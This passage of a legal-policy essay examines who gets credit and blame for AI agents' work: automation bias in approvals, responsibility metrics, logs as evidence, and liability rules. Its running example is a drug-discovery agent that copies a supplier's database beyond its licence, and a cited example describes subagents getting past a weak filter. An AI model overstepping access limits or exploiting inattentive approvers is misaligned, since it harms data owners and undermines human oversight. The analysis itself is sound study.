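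Sterz and colleagues found that the list covers causal power, knowledge and self-control, but barely covers intentions. They also noted that it mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both. More fundamentally, Article 14 makes good supervision possible but doesn't ensure it. Article 26(2) partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use a system to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

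These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. The drug company's agent would probably fall into neither group.

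### How people supervise agents

Laws like Article 14 are based on the assumption that people who can supervise a system well will often do so. Psychologists have long doubted this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence. The bias gets worse when a system is reliable. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other work is rational when a system almost never fails, and that people may become careless after a long time without trouble. They also mention studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors, so the bias is not inevitable.

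In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 143 of 1,053 professional testers (13.6%) refused a coding agent's permission request that showed a clearly dangerous command. A research company had paid the testers to work with the agent, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. The dangerous command replaced the real one in a single request partway through each session, and approving it had no actual effect. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

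The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose, so ordinary developers may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing an automatic check to replace most manual approvals. But even if ordinary developers rejected the command three times as often as the testers did, most of them would have approved it.

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. A more revealing figure is that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently can say no. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and changing it takes little effort because the work hasn't started. A permission request often consists of a single command, and it interrupts somebody who has already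 agreed to the plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

People also focus on plans when they make decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. On average, each of their messages set off around ten actions. Leaving the methods to the agent is sensible when those methods are harmless, but at the drug company they caused the harm, even though everyone had agreed on the goal.

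Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents' autonomy found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval more often than beginners did, but also interrupted it more. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run this way in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked.

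Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and start watching the work as a whole, ready to step in. That would be better supervision than clicking through requests. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The study also did not test whether they interrupt at the right moments, and a person who often corrects an agent's choice of software library can still miss a command that deletes customer records.

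Human supervision was less common on complex tasks. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none. The agent partly compensated by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions help, but a supervisor who only answers them relies on the agent to recognise which decisions are important.

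Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether those people are in a position to intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents, so it naturally prefers lighter rules, but the tester experiment supports its point about approvals. The case for watching and interrupting is less certain, especially outside programming. Developers can run code to see whether it works, but checking an agent's work in law or medicine may take nearly as much expertise as doing it.

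### The approver

The approver deserves no credit for the molecule. His clicks let the agent continue but contributed nothing to its structure. His power to veto every step doesn't change this, for the same reason that "intellectual domination" over an AI system doesn't make anyone an inventor.

He could have earned some credit by refusing a step for a chemical reason and proposing a correction, like the chemist who told an agent which atom to replace. If the final molecule contained his correction, he would have supplied part of it, though the size of that part would have to be measured. A plain refusal would have contributed much less, because the agent would have had to find an alternative itself.

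Whether he is to blame is a separate question. He had causal power, assuming the agent would have waited for his answer, and nobody forced him to click, so his blame depends mainly on what he knew or could easily have found out.

If the agent asked to export every record in the supplier's database, and he knew that the licence covered only single entries, he is to blame for the copying. His position is worse than that of the head of research, who had to foresee what the agent might do, because he only had to read the request. Not knowing what was in it is no excuse, since he chose to approve it without looking.

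If the request consisted of a file name and several hundred lines of code, a careful approver might also have let it through. The careless approver would then deserve criticism for not doing his job, but his carelessness would have made no difference to the supplier. That excuse depends, though, on what would have happened if he had asked the agent what the code was for, since a truthful answer might have taken only one sentence.

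The number of requests matters too. If this was the three-hundredth request that day, the experiment with the paid testers suggests that few people would have noticed anything wrong. He is then less to blame, particularly if he had complained about the workload, and whoever designed the process is more to blame. A company that knows how people behave after fifty requests cannot reasonably treat the three-hundredth click as a safeguard. This company could have let the agent do routine work without asking, and sent any request to copy outside data to someone who knew the licence. If it kept the approver mainly to have a person to blame, his clicks would be even weaker evidence of control.

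## Measuring and proving the human share

The approver's blame depends on what he read before approving, and the specifier's credit depends on where her chemical core came from. Both have a stake in these facts, so their own accounts may not be enough to establish them. Some scholars think that in much work with agents, nobody could separate the human's part from the machine's even with full records.

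### The inseparability argument

Mukherjee and Chang describe a scholar who keeps asking a research agent about comparative constitutional law. The agent learns her preferences and begins adding foreign cases she never requested. Suppose one of those cases gives her the central idea of her next article. The idea could be credited to the agent, because it found the case, or to her, because the agent was following her interests.

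They think this leaves the law with a dilemma. A rule that credits people only for their own parts fails when nobody can tell the parts apart, but a rule that ignores contributions treats someone who wrote nine of ten chapters like someone who wrote none. The law could use one rule for separable works and another for the rest, but then litigants would fight over which works are separable. Two people who contributed equally might also get different results because one happened to leave better evidence of their work.

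One reply is that a threshold test needs no exact shares. A barman can tell that a man of sixty is old enough to drink without knowing his birthday. Similarly, the goal-giver falls short however one divides the rest of the run, because her sentence contained none of the molecule's structure. The court in *Dana-Farber* accepted Honjo, Freeman and Wood as joint inventors without assigning percentages.

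Mukherjee and Chang ask whether anyone can measure contributions reliably enough at the threshold, and they are right that cases near it are hard. Courts usually deal with such cases through the burden of proof, so whoever has to prove something loses if the evidence is inconclusive. This makes the test workable, but the outcome depends on who carries the burden. An author who can't show that a passage was hers loses the copyright in it, which Mukherjee and Chang consider a trap for users who did contribute. In US patent disputes, by contrast, a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence that the named inventors are wrong, so uncertainty protects the patent's owner. Entanglement is a good reason to think about who should carry the burden, but a weaker one to give up testing contributions and adopt functional equivalence.

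Mukherjee and Chang don't rule out measurement altogether. They hope that researchers will log large numbers of sessions and estimate statistically how much of a result the prompts explain. They point out that courts already accept estimates when calculating antitrust damages.

### Counting the changes

One way to measure a person's part in an outcome is by how close their act came to being decisive. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern call an act decisive if the outcome would have been different without it. They then find the smallest number of other changes, *k*, that would have made the act decisive. The person's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+*k*), or zero if their act was not a cause.

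In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. If the winner got all 11 votes, five other people would have had to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

The approver has a degree of 1 for the copying if the agent needed only his consent. If the agent asked two people, either click was enough, and both clicked, each has a degree of 1/2, because his consent would matter only if the other's were removed. A company could therefore halve its approver's score by appointing a redundant second approver, even if neither read anything.

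Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what they knew or ought to have known. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The head of research's degree of blame is 0.2 if a careful person in her position would have put the chance of copying at one in five. Like the law of negligence, this measure depends on risk. It leaves out how easily she could have prevented the harm, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that moral judgement also requires considering people's intentions and the alternatives they had.

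The measure matches some of the intuitions people have about responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, reports experiments in which the measure predicted better than simpler models how participants assigned responsibility within a group.

This measure is much less useful for assigning credit. The person who gave the agent its goal has a degree of 1 for the molecule, because the agent would not have run without her sentence. But so does everyone else who was necessary to the run, and patent law doesn't make people inventors just because they were necessary.

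### Measuring what the machine leaves open

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) objected that this kind of counting suits a known event with a known outcome. A system designer needs to know how much the human operator will contribute on average over many future events that depend partly on chance.

They start from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an outcome has probabilities *p*, its entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the possibilities. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The human's responsibility for the outcome *Z* is then

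*H*(*Z* given the automation's behaviour) / *H*(*Z*)

The score is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know everything the automated part observed, concluded and chose, divided by the total uncertainty. It is 0 if the machine's behaviour determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of that behaviour.

Suppose an agent proposes an action half the time, and nothing happens otherwise. A human approves 98% of its proposals at random.

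1. The action goes ahead in 0.5 × 0.98 = 49% of cases. An outcome split 49 to 51 has an entropy of 0.9997 bits.
2. When the agent proposes nothing, no uncertainty remains. When it proposes something, the human's answer is split 98 to 2, which has an entropy of 0.1414 bits. Averaged over both situations, 0.0707 bits remain.
3. The score is 0.0707 / 0.9997, or about 0.07.

The table compares this human with one who decides each proposal by coin toss and with a careful reviewer who reads every proposal and rejects the 2% that are dangerous.

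| Human | Action goes ahead | Total uncertainty (bits) | Uncertainty left (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 98% at random | 49% | 0.9997 | 0.0707 | 0.07 |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 0.8113 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Refuses the dangerous 2% | 49% | 0.9997 | 0 | 0 |

The coin-tosser scores almost nine times as high as the person who approves nearly everything, but has no more control in any useful sense, since a dangerous proposal is as likely to get through as a harmless one. The careful reviewer scores zero because anyone who knew the text of a proposal could predict her answer. If the calculation included only whether the agent had made a proposal, and not its text, she would score 0.07, the same as the person who clicks at random.

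Influence on an outcome therefore counts as control only if it responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the outcome to change when the relevant reasons change, and of the three humans only the careful reviewer makes that happen. A low score should still lead a company to find out whether its approver agrees with the agent because the agent is right or because he isn't checking its work.

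Causal measures also undervalue a supervisor who rightly does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the different ways people take part in automated decisions, points out that someone watching a system that can run without them makes no causal difference to an output if they don't step in. That person can still be in control, just as a lifeguard is in control of a pool on a day when nobody gets into trouble.

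An average over many events also doesn't show what someone contributed to one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds three measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction. All three still capture only causal responsibility.

### What the experiments found

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested its measure on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide from its length whether an item was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. The overlap was larger for half the students, which made their task harder. An automatic classifier also showed its verdict as a red or green square. Every student worked with both a poor classifier,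 right 69% of the time, and a good one, right 87% of the time.

The theory predicts how large a share of the decision a perfectly rational inspector would keep. With the easier task and the poor classifier, it predicted 87% and the students kept 85%. With the harder task and the good classifier, it predicted only 12% but the students kept 46%. They overestimated their own ability, and would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the classifier every time. In a second experiment, 30 other students kept 43% when the theory again predicted 12%.

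Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the predicted and measured averages correlated at 0.98. Given those two large gaps, the correlation is mainly evidence that the theory predicts in which conditions people will keep a larger or smaller share, and weaker evidence that it predicts how large the share will be. The task was also a single yes-or-no judgement, far simpler than supervising an agent through hundreds of steps.

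The students who kept too much of the decision made the results worse, so requiring supervisors to have a large share in the outcome could do the same. Douer and Meyer instead warn lawmakers that putting a human in the loop doesn't ensure a meaningful contribution when the system is much better at the task.

The students judged their own contributions fairly accurately, but their ratings depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on what they had done. This is a reason to be cautious about people's testimony on their own part in an agent's work.

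### Measuring the human share of a text

For written work, the simplest method is to count words. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of essays that students wrote with ChatGPT, measures the share of words in the final essay that the student wrote. A second measure takes the student's share of all additions and deletions, so a student gets credit for cutting ChatGPT's text. Under both measures, ChatGPT's sentences would count as the student's own if the student retyped them.

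*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the person's prompt helps a language model predict the finished text. The model assigns a probability to each word, and less probable words carry more information. If a text carries 100 units of information for a model that has not seen the prompt and 40 for one that has, the prompt accounts for the other 60, so the human contribution is 60%.

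Xie and colleagues had models write news articles, poems and abstracts from prompts that supplied a complete draft, a summary, a title or only a subject. The scores fell in that order, as they should. Human judges compared 1,500 pairs of texts whose scores differed by more than ten points and agreed with the ranking in 95.93% of them. In two examples from real conversations with ChatGPT, an editing job scored 92.86% and a creative-writing request scored 16.14%. The researchers cautioned that the score measures information, not creativity or authorship.

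*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) shows why that caution matters. In its tests, models had to write a news article from its title and include eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11. Nobody could guess such a code without the prompt, but it is easy to predict with the prompt, so it earns almost full credit while adding nothing to the story. With one small model, the codes raised the average score from 55% to 75%, above the score of articles written from a summary of the key ideas. With another, the same articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator was given the whole prompt and 15% when the codes were removed from it.

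Random codes are easy to spot, and in a test with one model they gave a polished human draft no advantage. Amin and colleagues also point out that a transcript doesn't show who wrote the prompt, a problem no better formula can fix. One person may work out all the claims in an article and ask a model to polish them. Another may have a model produce the same claims, paste them in and make the same request. Suppose the first person contributed 80% and the second nothing. Their transcripts are identical, so any estimate based on the transcripts must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points for one of them.

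Scores based on wording are even less suited to inventions. The importance of William Link's one-piece lens did not depend on how predictable his words were.

### Corroboration

Patent courts have long dealt with people who exaggerate their part in an invention, though they have never tried to calculate percentages. In *Price v. Symsek* (1993), where one claimant to an invention accused another of taking it, the Federal Circuit confirmed that an inventor's own testimony cannot prove conception without corroboration. People tend to remember events in their own favour, and some inventors falsify their records, as Yoon did in the trocar case.

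The court applied patent law's rule of reason, under which judges weigh all the evidence together to decide whether the inventor's story is credible. Corroboration may come from a colleague, a letter or a dated sketch. Judges can see what a drawing contains, so its content needs no corroboration, but they may want independent evidence of who drew it and when.

### What logs and approval records can show

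A prompt log can be better evidence than a laboratory notebook. If the agent's provider keeps a copy, a computer that the user doesn't control timestamps each message. The log can therefore establish the order of events, which decided most of the AZT case. If a chemist's message proposes replacing an oxygen atom with nitrogen, and the agent first draws that version five minutes later, she has good evidence that the change was hers. If the agent drew it before any human mentioned it, anyone who claims to have thought of it earlier will need other evidence.

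The log identifies the account, however, but not who was typing or where the words came from. The chemist may have pasted her suggestion from another model. A log also omits whatever people think but don't type, so someone who works out a structure on the train home should write it down or tell a colleague. And, as with Langer's x-ray photographs, a file in the log doesn't prove that anyone read it.

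Mukherjee and Chang argue that even a perfect log could not show where an idea came from, because it records the messages but not how the model incorporated the user's feedback. This is a real problem for the scholar and her foreign cases, but it matters less for a patent, since inventors may take suggestions from anyone. If the agent's output gave a chemist a hint and she then worked out the structure herself, she conceived it. The court needs to know only that she had the structure in mind before the agent produced it.

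A record of approvals proves even less unless it includes what the approver saw. An entry that reads "approved, 14:02" could follow careful study or none. The time taken is mostly useful for showing that someone didn't read what he approved. Someone who approves several hundred lines of code in two seconds hasn't read them, but someone who takes ten minutes may have been reading or doing something else. A company that wants better evidence could occasionally plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as in the experiment with paid testers, and record who refuses it.

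### Keeping records in 2026

Companies have a reason not to keep good records. A log with one sentence from a human and a finished molecule from the agent is strong evidence against the named inventor's claim to the invention, and a competitor's lawyers can demand it in a lawsuit. Without the log, the competitor may fail to meet its burden of proof.

Investors could still give companies a reason to document human contributions. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that uncertainty about attribution is a separate risk that should lower the price of AI-assisted inventions. If buyers come to agree, companies with this documentation will get more for their patents.

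The law firm Crowell advises seeking patent claims that each reflect human invention, which implies keeping records for each claim. For each limitation in a claim, a company would note who thought of it, when, and which message, sketch or witness supports this. Mukherjee and Chang would require people who seek copyright under their proposal to keep logs of prompts and edits, disclose the models and versions they used, and certify that a human reviewed and approved the final work. The certification adds little by itself, because someone could sign it without reviewing the work. Amin and colleagues recommend authenticated logs and revision histories, which are harder to fake, but acknowledge that these records don't establish what a contribution was worth.

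At the drug company, the specifier's brief should carry a reliable date, and she should keep any earlier notes or sketches of the chemical core. These could prove that the core was hers before the agent started, though not that she had the rest of the molecule in mind. For the approver, the company needs to keep the exact text of the export request, a record of when it appeared and when he clicked, and the number of requests he had already answered that day.

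## Naming a responsible human for what an agent does

The drug company can answer the supplier faster by naming the employee responsible for the agent than by searching its logs. He signed a form taking on that role before the run began, but he never gave the agent an instruction, saw its requests or asked what it could reach. If his signature settles who is responsible, nobody has to find out what the other four did.

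In a paper quoted in *Governing agentic AI* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law has long treated some non-humans as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. This worked because each had human officeholders whom courts could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have nobody in that position, and in her view making the agent a legal person would not solve the problem. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also separates the legal status of an AI system from the question of who answers for its conduct.

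### Payment, precautions and fault

A rule that names a responsible person can do three different jobs:

- It can settle who pays if something goes wrong.
- It can settle who must take precautions beforehand.
- It can settle who was at fault afterwards.

A legal fiction can be a fair way to decide who pays. Even if nobody at the drug company planned the copying or was careless about it, the law could treat the copying as the company's own act, because the company chose to use the agent, hoped to profit from it and could have bought insurance. The company would then have to pay without anyone being accused of wrongdoing. Taking the money from the named person's salary would be much less fair, since he gained little from the agent and probably couldn't cover the loss.

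Naming someone to take precautions can lead to them actually being in charge, even if they are unprepared at first. A newly appointed office fire warden may know nothing about fire exits, but once she has keys, training and an hour a week to check the doors, she really is in charge of them. If nobody were appointed, everyone might assume that somebody else had checked. But if the office gives the warden no keys, she is in charge in name only.

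Fault depends on what someone did, knew or neglected, so no rule can establish it in advance. Appointing the warden doesn't make her careless, just as signing an inventor's declaration doesn't mean the signer had the idea. The law sometimes punishes people who weren't at fault, for example by fining a shop for contaminated food that it couldn't have detected. Such fines may encourage caution, but a shopkeeper who checked everything still doesn't deserve blame.

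An appointment can lead to real fault, though. If the warden had the keys and never checked the doors, she would be to blame when people found an exit locked, because she would have neglected a duty the appointment gave her.

### Contracts that no human read

Contract law has held people to deals made by their machines for decades. The standard text in the United States is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

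Under the Act, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, including one carried out through software. The Massachusetts General Court's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If the drug company's purchasing software orders solvent overnight from a seller's software, the company can't refuse to pay just because its staff were asleep.

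The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer model for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. In December the UN General Assembly recommended that states consider it, but it has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the law, the parties can agree in advance whose act an automated action counts as (UNCITRAL, 2025). Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, the official guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person may be a company, and doesn't need to have known what the system was doing.

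An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution, but an optional article offers some protection. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 5,000 litres of solvent instead of 50. Under that article, the seller can't rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. A seller who had supplied 50 litres every month for years would probably have to check with the company before delivering.

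UNCITRAL's model law separates attribution from liability. Attribution identifies the person "behind" an output, while the legal consequences depend on other laws. Another article bars a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because the party used an automated system. A court can therefore use the model law to attribute an order to a person without implying that anyone acted badly.

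Businesses may soon have standard wording for the agreements that the model law encourages. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted such terms for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the institute had not approved them as of late May.

### "The AI did it"

California has addressed harm more directly, without naming a responsible person. Under a state law, AB 316, people and companies sued over harm that an AI system allegedly caused may not argue in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law applies to those who developed, modified or used the system. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

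The law does not make every user of an AI system liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm. They can also present evidence that other people or organisations were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) reports that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The state's older rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care still applies.

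AB 316 bars one argument but allows another that is close to it. If the supplier sued in California, the drug company could not argue that the agent had decided on its own to copy the database. It could argue that no careful company would have expected the copying, and might use the same log as evidence. But to make that argument, the company would have to explain what it knew about the agent and which precautions it took. Whether the company was at fault would still depend on the evidence.

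### Moving responsibility out of the driver's seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 generally protects the person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for how a car drives while it is driving itself, for example if it runs a red light. Responsibility moves to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. That company must show that it has the competence and money for the role, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation.

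The person in the seat keeps some duties, such as making sure the car has insurance and taking over within a set time when the car signals them to. Under an earlier law, from 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim whether or not anyone has been found at fault, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was. The company's duty to keep the car safe starts long before any accident.

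Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the full scheme needed detailed regulations before it could start. In June 2025 the government said it was aiming to start the scheme in the second half of 2027.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance for AI agents in general, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. Under the framework, an organisation remains accountable for what its agents do and should clearly divide the work of controlling them among managers, technical staff, users and outside suppliers. It should also choose the points at which a human must approve an action, and check that the approvals work. Naming people in this way gives them precautions to take, while the organisation remains answerable to outsiders.

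### Who could prevent the harm, and who can pay

Most agents have no licensing scheme like the one for British cars, so courts will need more general criteria. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the "many hands" problem, in which an agent's designers, deployers and users can each blame one another or the agent. Making people liable in proportion to the control they exercised would encourage them to exercise less. The drug company would then face the least liability if it gave the agent a login and never checked its work.

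Kolt therefore suggests considering how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to put things right. The evidence would include who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had money and technical staff. The drug company could have restricted the agent's login, and it can probably afford to compensate the supplier. The named person could do neither, unless his role came with powers that the form doesn't mention.

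The two criteria can point to different parties. Suppose a small clinic switches off an agent's safeguards and the agent leaks patients' records. The clinic could easily have prevented the leak but may be unable to compensate the patients, while the developer can compensate them but may have done nothing wrong. Making the developer pay could be good policy, particularly if it can recover some of the money from the clinic. But being able to pay doesn't put the developer at fault, so Kolt's criteria are better for deciding who pays and who takes precautions than for deciding who deserves blame.

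Kolt also draws on the law on human agents, which makes employers and other principals liable for negligently choosing, training or supervising their agents. That liability covers only foreseeable harm, and he doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is unpredictable and hard for outsiders to examine. It could be reasonable to drop the limit when deciding who should pay compensation, but not when deciding who is to blame.

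*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) discusses a different difficulty, which arises when rules depend on intention. In US copyright law, a person can infringe without meaning to, but "willful" infringers may owe up to $150,000 per work. If the agent has no intentions and its user didn't know about the copying, nobody infringed willfully. A company might then lower its legal risk by giving dubious jobs to an agent.

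Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by judging the people who design and use AI systems by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done to reduce the risk. Replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce the care anyone owes. If the drug company would have to compensate the supplier for copying by a human research assistant, it should have to do so for copying by the agent.

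Ayres and Balkin's argument is less convincing for criminal punishment. They note that, to protect liberty, the law often requires proof of a person's actual state of mind, since people who fear punishment for innocent mistakes may stop speaking or acting. They argue that an AI program has no liberty to protect. That is true of today's programs, but the person who would go to prison does have liberty. Ayres and Balkin partly allow for this by applying mostly ordinary defamation law to a human who publishes an AI system's false statements. When calculating a company's damages, a court can reasonably presume that an agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, but it should not use the same presumption to convict an employee of an offence that requires knowledge.

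### Finding out whose agent it was

These rules are of little use to the supplier if it can't tell whose agent copied its data. Kolt describes proposals for agent identifiers, which would show that an AI agent was involved in an activity and could lead investigators to the person or organisation behind it. One proposal combines them with activity logs and live monitoring, and another compares them to business registrations.

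A car's number plate works in a similar way. When a speed camera catches a car, the plate identifies the registered keeper, who in Britain must then tell the police who was driving. The plate doesn't prove that the keeper was speeding. If the agent's requests had carried an identifier, the supplier might have phoned the drug company on the day of the export instead of discovering the copying a month later.

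Identifiers will work better against accidents than against crime, because someone who wants an agent to do harm can remove the identifier or steal another. An agent that starts other agents must also pass its identifier on to them, or nobody can trace their actions back to a responsible human. An identifier that leads only to one employee becomes useless when she changes jobs, so it should also lead to the company.

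### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang, who proposed functional equivalence for inventions, use a different fiction for harm. Their *Operational Agency* (2026) begins with an example from Roman law, under which slaves had no legal personality but could run a business with a fund that their master had entrusted to them. If the master had ordered a transaction, he was liable for all of it. Otherwise, he was liable for dealings connected with the fund only up to its value.

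The Roman rule increased a master's liability with his involvement and made him pay something even when he had ordered nothing. A similar cap on liability would be convenient for companies that give an agent a fixed budget, but it suits traders who choose to deal with the agent and can first ask how much money it has. The supplier never agreed to let the agent copy its database. The start-up's agent sent out more than $12,000 in false invoices but had only $300, so it could not have repaid the victims if they had all paid.

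Mukherjee and Chang's own proposal has no such cap. They would have courts examine an agent as if it had purposes, foresight and standards of care, to find evidence about the people who shaped it. The agent's goals and rewards help show what its developers intended, its predictions and logged warnings help show what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards help show whether they took enough care. Mukherjee and Chang call this fiction "permeable" because it lets a court examine the human choices behind the agent, whereas a corporation's legal personality can shield the people behind it.

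They judge care with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a download limit would have cost the drug company $500, the chance of copying was 2%, and copying would cost the supplier $300,000. Then *PL* is $6,000, so the company should have set the limit. If the chance had been 0.01%, *PL* would have been only $30. These numbers are usually guesswork, but an agent's warnings can help a court estimate them.

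Mukherjee and Chang draw a causal graph to show how several people contributed to a result. Its points are people, organisations and AI agents, and its arrows are acts such as designing an agent or prompting it. Each arrow is weighted heavy, moderate or light, according to the evidence on purpose, foresight and care. Agents appear in the graph but never bear liability.

One of their examples is close to the copied database. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts other agents that copy protected material. The developer had rewarded fast data collection over legal compliance, ignored tests that revealed the problem and installed a filter that was easy to evade. The developer's arrow is heavy, and the user's is light. If the user had told the agent to get around a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

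Mukherjee and Chang also apply the method to a real accident involving a Cruise robotaxi. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's software mistook the collision for a sideways impact and tried to pull over, dragging the trapped pedestrian about 20 feet. Because the robotaxi had no driver to blame, they put the heavy arrow between Cruise and its driving system. They note that a competitor, Waymo, had designed its cars to brake to a full stop after a collision, and that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software.

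Waymo's design is good evidence that a safer response was feasible. But Mukherjee and Chang also rely on Cruise's recall and its investigation after the accident to argue that the company should have known about the fault. An investigation can prove that a fault existed without proving that a careful company would have found it earlier. The penalties they list, of up to $1.5 million, were for incomplete or false reports about the accident, so they don't prove this either.

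A judge still has to decide what gives an arrow more weight, so the graph organises the evidence but does not measure blame. Its main advantage over naming a responsible person on a form is that it can be used to clear people. If a well-designed agent causes harm that no reasonable developer could have foreseen, Mukherjee and Chang would find no fault. The victim would then need some other rule to get compensation.

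### The moral crumple zone

Cruise's car had nobody in the driver's seat, but when someone sits there, that person may take most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human with limited control can likewise absorb the blame and protect the technology and the companies behind it. Mukherjee and Chang use her idea to warn that when a system is opaque, its operator can be blamed while the design choices that made it opaque stay hidden.

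In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was the car's safety operator. US crash investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and concluded that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two operators to one.

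In 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez bore some of the responsibility. Watching the road was her job, she had a working brake pedal, and she might well have saved Herzberg by looking up. The case still fits Elish's description, because the only person convicted of a crime was the one with the least power over the design of the car and the job. Uber's managers could have foreseen that a lone operator would eventually stop paying attention, and they had removed two safeguards against it.

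Looking for one person to blame can be even more misleading with AI agents, which often have no equivalent of a driver. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it, but warns against scapegoating a person when the harm may not be traceable to any one person's decision. These positions are consistent if the owner has to pay for the harm and take precautions, while blame depends on the evidence about each person.

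### Will a named person demand power?

Naming a person as responsible for an agent might give that person the control they are supposed to have already. Someone who expects to answer for an agent has good reason to ask for its logs, a say in what it can access and the authority to stop it. Professional engineering is an encouraging precedent, because an engineer who could lose her licence for sealing plans she didn't supervise will insist on supervising them. The client can't easily find a replacement who won't insist, because any other engineer would risk a licence too.

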